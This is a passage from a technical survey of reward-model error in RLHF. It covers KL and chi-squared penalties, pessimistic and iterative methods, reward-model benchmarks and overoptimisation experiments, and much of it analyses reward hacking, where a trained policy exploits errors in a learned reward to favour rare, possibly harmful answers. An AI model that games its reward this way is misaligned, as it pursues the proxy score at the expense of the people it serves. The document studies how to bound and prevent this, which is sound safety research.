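| KL penalty, scores from 0 to 1, λ = 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.0000005 |

Keeping the scores between 0 and 1 also prevents the failure described in the previous section, where a bad answer with a reference probability of one in a million needed a lead of 1.6 points to reach 90% at λ = 0.1. The lead can now be at most 1 point, which multiplies the answer's odds by about 22,000 and raises its probability to about 2%. Even this requires every other answer to score 0. If good answers are common and score close to 1, the bad answer's probability barely increases.

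The protection is weaker for answers that are less rare. If all other answers scored 0, an answer with a reference probability above about 1 in 2,500 could still reach a probability of 90%.

Clipping scores to between 0 and 1 would also leave many good and bad answers tied, because real reward models often give scores that vary by several points. Developers can instead rescale the scores to fit the interval, but this has the same effect as increasing λ.

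### A bound based on the average shift

B is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, even if the trained policy reaches that ratio on very few answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead. They prove that

error in the policy's value ≤ coverage coefficient × root-mean-square error under D.

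The coverage coefficient is the square root of 1 + χ²(π ‖ D), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For a single prompt,

1 + χ²(π ‖ D) = average over D of [π(a) / D(a)]².

The bound follows from applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the product of the probability ratio and the reward model's error. The average of this product is at most the root-mean-square of the ratio times the root-mean-square of the error. The KL penalty is the same under the learned and true rewards, so it cancels.

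For best-of-16 sampling without ties, an answer that outscores a fraction u of the reference policy's answers becomes 16u^15 times as likely. This ratio is 16 for the top-scoring answer and about 0.0005 for the median answer. The average squared ratio is 16² / 31, or 8.3, so the coefficient is about 2.9. A root-mean-square error of about 0.0035 therefore keeps the error in value within 0.01. For the KL-penalised policy with λ = 0.1, the average squared ratio is at most the largest ratio, e^10. The coefficient is therefore at most e^5, or 148, and a root-mean-square error of about 0.00007 is enough to stay within the same limit.

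These limits look looser than the earlier ones, but they depend on root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes. The coarse reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.054, nearly the same as its average error of 0.052. The spiked model's is 0.125, ten times its average error. So the chi-squared bound is more useful when errors are of similar size, and the bound with B can be tighter when a few are very large.

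Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in answers. Suppose dangerous prompts make up 0.1% of the reward model's training prompts but 5% of those in use. The factor for prompts is then about 1.8, and the overall coefficient for best-of-16 can be as high as 5.3. If users invent a kind of prompt that is absent from the training data, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no protection. This matters for jailbreaks, because limiting how far the answers move does not limit the shift in prompts.

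The paper is purely theoretical, and developers would struggle to apply its bound to a real chatbot. Tang and colleagues point out that nobody can normally observe the root-mean-square error directly, because people's comparisons do not reveal the true reward of an answer.

They also analyse a kind of clipping that reduces the penalty for rare answers, whereas clipping rewards limits how much a policy can gain from them. Developers estimate the KL divergence from the logarithm of the probability ratio for each sampled answer, and they often clip extreme values to make training more stable. This changes the objective in a way that more samples cannot correct. A policy that always gave a one-in-a-million answer would have a log-ratio of 13.8, so at λ = 0.1 its penalty would be 1.38 points. Clipping the log-ratio at 5 would reduce that penalty to 0.5 points.

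### What a limited shift still allows

Limiting how far the policy moves also limits how much it can improve. If the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with B = 16 can give it at most 1.6% of the time. The guarantee is therefore that the trained policy's return is at most 2B × ε below that of the best policy within the same limit. Its regret against the best possible policy may still be high.

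Harmful answers that the reference policy already gives can also remain or become more common. If it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, a best-of-16 policy might do so for up to 16 in 10,000. This cap holds no matter how wrong the reward model is, so best-of-16 sampling cannot make a nearly impossible answer common. A harmful answer with a reference probability of 10^−12 stays below 2 × 10^−11. With B = 22,000, the cap offers no protection against a harmful answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 prompts.

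Rare disasters can occur even when the average error under the trained policy is small, and methods that constrain harm separately have the same weakness if they constrain an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from the reward a fixed multiple of the amount by which a policy's average learned cost exceeds a threshold. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a multiple of 100 guarantees that the optimal policy's average cost exceeds the threshold by at most 0.01.

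Pandit and colleagues say that this enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer. The latter would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which they expect to make optimisation brittle. The guarantee also concerns cost as estimated by a learned model. That model agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, so its mistakes could easily matter more than a margin of 0.01. In practice, they use a moderate penalty weight instead of the one the theorem requires.

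### Penalising the probability ratio

The bounds depend on the probability ratio, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

A policy that gives the one-in-a-million answer 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 12, but the square root of its chi-squared divergence is 900. At λ = 0.1, the penalties are 1.2 and 90 points. The reward model would have to overrate the answer by about 100 points, instead of 1.6, to make the move worthwhile under the chi-squared penalty.

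If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the chi-squared penalty would be about 32 times larger, and overrating the answer by a given amount would cause a root-mean-square error about 32 times smaller. The chi-squared penalty grows as fast as the mistake becomes harder to detect, while the KL penalty grows more slowly.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned reward, which they call a proxy, has a correlation of ρ > 0 with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy, and let the gain be the trained policy's improvement over the reference policy. They prove that

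true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ.

The formula subtracts the part of the learned gain that could be due to error. It applies only if the trained policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does, because the correlation provides no information about any other behaviour.

In best-of-16 sampling with normally distributed learned scores, the learned gain is about 1.77 standard deviations and the square root of χ² is about 2.69. With ρ = 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.66 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. The break-even correlation is about 0.76 for best-of-16 and about 0.99 for best-of-1,000. A correlation of 0.76 is far less demanding than the infeasibly small errors that the unrestricted guarantee requires, but the resulting guarantee is also much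 weaker.

The algorithm maximises

learned return − λ × √χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the learned reward. The reference policy has no gain and no penalty, so the best policy for this objective has a lower bound of at least zero. Its true return therefore cannot fall below the reference policy's, provided that developers know ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this avoids a loss but does not guarantee an improvement.

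The RLHF test of the method used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and a smaller one to provide the learned reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
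| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better and gave more consistent results, but its lead of 0.13 is small compared with the variation between runs under the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best weights, which developers could not do.

The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the learned reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. They train a second network to estimate these differences.

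With this penalty, the median true reward was −47,600, compared with −72,600 for the reference policy and −599,000 without a penalty. A KL penalty on actions alone gave −73,400, which avoided the large drop but did not improve on the reference policy. For a chatbot that gives one answer per episode, penalising actions and penalising situation-action pairs are equivalent, but the two can differ for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

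A learned reward with a given correlation is compatible with many true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst of them. They find this worst case exactly, which leads to a sharper bound:

true gain ≥ ρ × learned gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − learned gain²).

The improvement comes from the last term. The part of the shift in behaviour that raises the learned reward cannot also exploit errors unrelated to that reward. For best-of-16 with ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.66 to 0.70 standard deviations, but the break-even correlation remains 0.76.

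Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with the earlier one in five environments, including an RLHF task with a 70-million-parameter model as the learned reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The new algorithm's policies had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are partly to be expected, since the algorithm trains for them.

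In the experiments, the original algorithm did not train its ratio-estimating network for long enough, so its policies still reached some situations that the reference policy rarely or never visited. Training the network longer reduced this problem. Choosing the correlation is harder, because Liu and colleagues know of no principled method. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.4 for RLHF. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee does not apply.

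### Lowering scores that are uncertain

A reward model may score an answer like C highly only because the data contain little information about it. Pessimistic methods therefore lower each score in proportion to its uncertainty, so an answer needs good evidence as well as a high score to be preferred.

If every lowered score is at most the true reward, the trained policy's true return is at least its lowered return. The trained policy maximises lowered return, so its lowered return is at least that of any comparison policy. Its true return can therefore fall below a comparison policy's by at most the difference between the comparison policy's true and lowered returns.

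In the cleaning example, suppose developers lower A's score from 4 to 3.9 and C's score to 0 or less. The trained policy must then earn at least 3.9, even though the data cover C very badly. With pessimism, developers need good data only for the policy they want to match, instead of having to worry about errors on any answer that the policy might exploit. This is why the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues can work when maximising the learned reward fails.

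The difficult part is finding lowered scores that never exceed the true reward. If the data contain no answers in some style, deciding how far to lower the scores of such answers requires an assumption about how the reward model generalises. Lowering them to the worst possible reward would be safe, but the policy would then avoid every unfamiliar answer, including the good ones.

A common way to estimate uncertainty in a reward model is to train several and measure how much they disagree. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) attached ten output layers to a single language model and trained them on about 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged above 4 on each dataset they examined. Their paper, *Towards Reliable Alignment*, increases the KL penalty on answers on which the layers disagree, rather than lowering the scores directly.

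Their theory assumes that the error on each answer is normally distributed, has a mean of zero, and is independent of the errors on other answers. Under these assumptions, they prove that taking variance into account does not make a policy more likely to perform worse than the reference policy. The proof applies when the squared distance between policies is limited, but in practice they use a KL penalty instead.

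The experiment compared 40 copies of the small language model GPT-2 trained with the new penalty to 40 trained with the ordinary one. The prompts were the first few words of film reviews, and the answers were at most ten tokens long. A larger reward model scored the answers.

| Policy | Mean reward | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.34 | 0.06 |
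| Penalty adjusted for uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that the adjusted method is more stable and averse to risk. But it gave up most of the improvement, and the table does not support the claim that it makes a loss less likely. If the rewards in each group were normally distributed, about 39% of the adjusted policies would fall below the reference policy's mean, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The adjusted method is safer only against larger losses, since ordinary policies become more common than adjusted ones only below a reward of about 0.12.

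The independence assumption is also doubtful. All ten output layers use the same internal representation of an answer, which Banerjee and Gopalan froze before training the layers together. If that representation makes a harmful style look like a helpful one, all ten layers may overrate it by a similar amount. Their scores would then differ little where a warning was most needed. In the RLHF experiment by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than their method.

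### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

Developers can also keep the shift small by collecting new data as the policy changes. They train for a while, ask people to compare the new policy's answers, update the reward model, and resume training.

Suppose that at each stage no answer may become more than 10 times as likely as in the latest data. For a tolerance of 0.01, the reward model's error must then be at most 0.001 at every stage. After four stages, an answer could be 10,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Without new labels, a shift of that size would require an error below 0.000001. However, each stage can lower the true return by up to (10 + 1) × 0.001, or 0.011, so four stages could lower it by up to 0.044.

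New labels also make it harder for a rare mistake to grow unnoticed. Suppose the reference policy uses some harmful style in one answer in a million, and the reward model overrates that style. Before the style appears in one answer in ten, it must first appear in about one in 1,000. At that point, 10,000 comparisons would include about 20 answers in the style, and if labellers recognised the harm, their labels could correct the reward model.

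Kang analyses a version of this process that updates after every comparison. In each round, the current policy produces several answers to a prompt and a person picks the best. The algorithm fits a reward model to all the choices so far, then calculates a new penalised policy from the reference policy. Kang measures the loss as how much worse the answer with the highest learned reward is than the truly best answer. The total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are. If all the data come from the reference policy, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

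This result is compatible with that of Fluri and colleagues. The theorem assumes that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right and that the best answer to each prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin. The margin condition is hard to meet when two good answers differ only by a comma. The theorem also doesn't specify its constants, and rare answers can make them very bad. If a dangerous answer is rare, the exponential improvement can hardly start until the data contain some evidence about it.

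New labels cost time and money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They give each old comparison a weight that reflects how much more likely the current policy is to produce its two answers:

weight = [π(preferred) × π(rejected)] / [π_ref(preferred) × π_ref(rejected)].

The method then retrains the reward model with these weights. A reward model with limited capacity cannot fit every answer well, so the weights prioritize accuracy on the answers that the current policy gives. As the number of comparisons grows, the reward model's loss on those answers approaches the lowest that a model of its kind can achieve. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, even with unlimited data.

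The guarantee becomes weak when the policy has moved far. With N comparisons, the bound on the excess loss includes the term

W × C × √[2 ln(2/δ) / N],

where W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Each weight multiplies two probability ratios, so a policy with B = 16 can have weights up to 256. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, keeping this term below 0.01 would take about 74,000 comparisons if W were 1, but about 5 billion if W were 256. Weights also cannot add information about an answer that the old data do not contain.

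Large weights make training noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments. This turns a weight of a million into about 1.01, so the experiments apply only a very weak form of the correction that the theorem describes.

The full method nevertheless outperformed ordinary RLHF in a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, where a strong reward model replaced human judges. With three rounds of policy training, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, provided the labels and judged the results, the rates were 70.4% for the new method and 57.0% for ordinary RLHF.

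Much of the improvement seems to come from another change, which lets the policy move further overall. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original reference policy. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the time, moving the reference point without correcting the reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Letting the policy move further with the same reward model therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain. These win rates measure average summary quality, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would prevent a rare harmful answer.

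## How accurate reward models are and what optimisation does to them

The guarantees described so far require an expected error between 0.004 and 10^−471. Developers normally publish a reward model's accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model gives the better answer the higher score, rather than its expected error.

### Benchmark results up to September 2026

Scores on the original RewardBench are close to saturation, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Some high scores may be partly due to overlap between training and test data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of Skywork-Reward, which once led the RewardBench ranking, removed 4,957 overlapping pairs from a training set of about 80,000.

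*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Real users wrote about 70% of them, and those had not appeared in any earlier benchmark. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best of the more than 100 reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 over six domains.

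| Domain | Prompts | Score of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 160 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 98.4 |
| Questions with several right answers | 102 | 81.2 |

A score of 84 is harder to reach when a model must pick the correct answer from four than from two. If its comparisons with the three wrong answers were independent, it would have to rank the correct answer above each wrong one 94% of the time. In the safety domain, the best model failed on about 15 of the 450 prompts.

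Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether style misleads a reward model. In its hard comparisons, the correct answer has a plainer style than the incorrect one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork model got 49.3% of the hard comparisons right, slightly worse than a coin flip. It also reports that a newer one, trained on 40 million preference pairs, averaged 96.0% over all levels of difficulty and got 93.5% of the hard comparisons right, which still leaves about one error in 15.

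Progress on difficult questions of fact and reasoning has been slower. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues compared about two dozen reward models in *Diffusion Reward Models*. The one with the highest average was another Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 8 billion parameters. It was right 73.4% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and scored 70.6% on a test of agreement with human preferences.

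### How often people agree with one another

A score of 70.6% could be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on how often people agree about the test answers. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Wang, He and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that two annotators agree 63% of the time and that every pair of answers is equally hard to judge. Each annotator must choose the more popular answer with probability 0.755, because 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. A reward model that always chose the more popular answer would therefore match only 75.5% of the labels. If annotators instead agreed completely on 26% of pairs and chose at random on the other 74%, they would still agree 63% of the time, but no reward model could match more than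 63% of the labels.

Low agreement between people is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. In the cleaning example, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, so two people would agree about this pair only 61% of the time.

Some disagreement between annotators looks more like a difference of opinion than noise. Wang, He and colleagues examined the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4, and found that 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. In another dataset, MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on the overall quality of 46% of the pairs. If half of the annotators think an answer is excellent and half think it is terrible, a middling score doesn't represent either opinion.

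People agree much more about harm. In MultiPref, annotators' judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent for 87% of the pairs. The labels that matter most for safety may therefore be more reliable than overall preferences. Even so, the reward model that Wang, He and colleagues developed got only 74% of the harmlessness comparisons in one benchmark right. It produces a range of possible scores for each answer, which indicates how certain it is. When they discarded the 30% of comparisons on which it was least certain, its accuracy rose only to 79%.

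### Why accuracy does not give the expected error

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't measure the size of errors. In the cleaning example, the spiked reward model is wrong whenever a pair includes the dangerous answer C. If we draw pairs of different answers from the reference policy, it ranks 96% correctly. Its accuracy would still be 96% if it gave C a score of 5,000 instead of 5, but its expected error would rise from 0.0125 to 12.5.

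A reward model can also have low accuracy but a tiny expected error. If two answers have true rewards of 3.500 and 3.501, swapping their scores makes the ranking wrong but changes each score by only 0.001. So a developer can't infer a reward model's expected error, even roughly, from knowing that it is 96% accurate.

Developers could try to recover the size of the differences from how often people choose each answer, but this would take many labels. They would need about 7,600 independent judgements of A against B to estimate the 73% preference for A to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would determine the difference in true reward to within about 0.05 points, or 1.3% of the reward range. This isn't precise enough to meet most of the required error limits, and it covers only one pair of answers to one prompt.

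Benchmark answers also come from the wrong source. A reward model in RLHF has to score answers from the policy in training, but the answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 language models and some human writers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training one reward model on answers from an existing public dataset and another on answers from the policy they were about to train. The table shows how accurate each model was on both kinds of answer.

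| Training data of the reward model | Accuracy on the public dataset | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who chose between these models using the public dataset would pick the one that is worse at judging the policy's answers. The second test also becomes outdated as the policy changes, because it uses only the policy's answers from before training.

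### What a test without failures can prove

Even if developers could solve all of these problems and check the reward model's score for any answer against the true reward, they would need a very large number of checks to establish that the model's error is very small.

If the reward model fails on a share p of answers, the probability that n independent checks find no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n checks without a failure, developers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

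This limits what developers can learn about the expected error. If the reward model is wrong by the full range of the true reward on a share p of answers, those answers add p to the expected error. To show that the expected error is below one in a million, developers must at least show that such errors occur on no more than one answer in a million. The table gives the number of checks this takes and the working time required, at one minute per check and 2,000 working hours per year.

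| Required expected error | Checks without a failure | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 10^−6 | 3 million | 25 years |
| 10^−12 | 3 trillion | 25 million years |

The first row is feasible, as is the error limit of 0.0006 for best-of-16 sampling, which needs about 5,000 checks. The second row is expensive but possible for a large company. The third, which corresponds to the example where the reference policy gives each harmful answer with probability 10^−12, is not feasible. If a reward model got all 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 right, that would show only that its failure rate is below about 0.7%, assuming the prompts were a random sample of those that matter.

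These numbers are optimistic. If people make a mistake in 1% of their judgements, 3 million checks will produce about 30,000 apparent failures that someone has to re-examine, even if the reward model is perfect. The numbers also hold only if no error can exceed the range of the true reward. If scores have no limit, no number of checks without a failure can bound the expected error, since a single answer outside the sample could have an arbitrarily high score.

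Developers can find rare events with fewer samples if they know where to look, as Angell and colleagues did when they steered language models towards harmful answers. This helps with known kinds of mistake but can't rule out unknown ones.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Researchers can train a policy against a reward model and measure what happens to the true reward, instead of measuring the reward model's error. This also requires a true reward that they can observe, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model.

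The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They optimised policies against each small model, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score throughout.

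The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward first rose and then fell. Simple formulas fit the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward is

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

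By calculus, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples. The number of samples required therefore protects best-of-n from the worst overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each step starts from the policy produced by the last one. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

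Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less steeply. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss comes from a larger model or from more data. Test loss may therefore help to compare reward models of the same family, though it can't guarantee safety.

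Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They give the example of a model that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise alone can't explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed errors would let the gold reward keep rising, as in Kwa and colleagues' positive result.

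Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher learned reward at any given KL divergence, but its gold reward was no higher. In this experiment, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training earlier. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more generally, a KL penalty protects a policy only by limiting how far it moves, and developers still have to know when to stop training.

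Collecting new labels during training should help more. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula implies an additional gain of β × d × ln k. Four stages would add about 1.4 × β × d. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. The small reward models learned from its labels and had the same architecture, so they might share some of its mistakes. The experiment compares one reward model with another, so it doesn't measure how far the labels are from what people want.

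### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the highest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min{ln M, K}).

The gain therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the KL limit or the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

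The theory behind this formula treats the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the best that a policy can do is to choose the best of these 2pM. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, which limits the average gain to

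σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A standard inequality comparing averages under two distributions bounds the gain in terms of the KL limit K. For every positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A KL limit of 2 therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a limit of 8 allows at most four.

Both limits apply to any method that learns from comparisons, including methods without an explicit reward model. They also hold when people choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable set of comparisons comes close to the combined limit, falling short by a factor of at most about √2 when K and M are large.

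The theory suggests how far developers should let a policy move. The distance depends partly on p, a simplified measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. With 300,000 comparisons, the two limits are equal at a KL divergence of 13.3 if p = 1 and 6.4 if p = 0.001. Setting the KL limit lower than this would give up some of the possible gain, and setting it higher would only allow more overoptimisation. But nobody knows the value of p for a real chatbot.

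Aouad and colleagues followed the method of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the learned ones had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from real conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and split the answers into 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They tested the models by sampling 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and finding the value of N for which best-of-N sampling earned the highest gold reward.

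This peak reward grew as predicted. For the smallest reward models, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for one based on √M and 57% for one based on M. The results were similar for the larger reward models and for an idealised form of training with a KL penalty, which reweighted the sampled answers instead of training a policy. When noise changed a third of the labels, the √(ln M) formula still explained about 95% of the variation.

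The experiment can't always distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest reward models, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation without noise, and with noise it fit slightly better than √(ln M). The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

Suppose a company has 300,000 comparisons and doubles them. If its gain is limited by data and exactly proportional to √(ln M), it rises by a factor of

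√(ln 600,000 / ln 300,000) = √(13.30 / 12.61) ≈ 1.027,

or less than 3%. The full theoretical formula with p = 0.001 gives an increase of about 5%. The curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted also include a constant, which changes the percentage somewhat. To double the gain under the simple formula, the company would have to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 300,000 to about 8 × 10^21.

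The theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. The calculations that led to an error limit of 10^−471 make a similar assumption. Real reward models do generalise between answers, but the gains in the experiment still grew only about as fast as the theory predicts. More labels of the same kind therefore seem unlikely to close a gap of many orders of magnitude between actual and required error. But the law describes the average reward, and a few thousand well-chosen labels might correct a specific rare mistake while hardly changing the average.

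Aouad and colleagues also chose N by looking at the gold reward, which a developer could not do. A developer who chose a larger N would get a gold reward below the peak. The experiment used neither human labels nor actual reinforcement learning, and Aouad and colleagues name both as directions for future work.

### Why a more accurate model can train a worse policy

Razin and colleagues show that choosing the most accurate reward model available doesn't always produce the best policy, because training also depends on how far apart the reward scores are.

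Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average for that prompt. If all the answers that the policy is likely to give have almost the same score, training has little to reinforce and progress is slow. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores by the *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

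(reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer.

In the cleaning example, the true rewards of 4, 3 and 0 have a variance of 0.37 under the reference policy. A reward model with scores of 4.00, 3.99 and 3.98 ranks every answer correctly, but the variance of its scores is about 14,000 times smaller, which makes the lower bound on training time about 24 times higher. For a simplified kind of policy, Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. The inaccurate model succeeds because it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

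Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Five learned reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own answers. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were much closer together. All the rewards were put on a common scale before training.

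The sixth model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first few rounds, training on some learned models even worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one round, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlation partly reflects the decision to include a perfectly accurate model with low variance, and there were too few reward models for the exact numbers to mean much.

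These results concern the speed of training more than its safety. Training improves the policy slowly if the reward model is perfectly accurate but has low variance, and an inaccurate model with high variance can quickly lead to a bad policy. When training with a learned reward model continued long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that training with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the reference policy, so accuracy is still valuable, especially for developers who want to keep the policy close to that reference.

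Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, because only the ranking of the answers affects which one the system returns. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. The findings of Malik and colleagues fit this. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers in tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, and the models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results.

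The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Low scores on RewardBench 2 roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models hardly improved the policy because they were based on a different language model from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of using the leading reward model itself.

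Razin and colleagues found the same dependence on the policy when they trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between language models. Training with the least accurate of the four, which had the highest variance, increased its scores the most, but without a matching rise in true reward.

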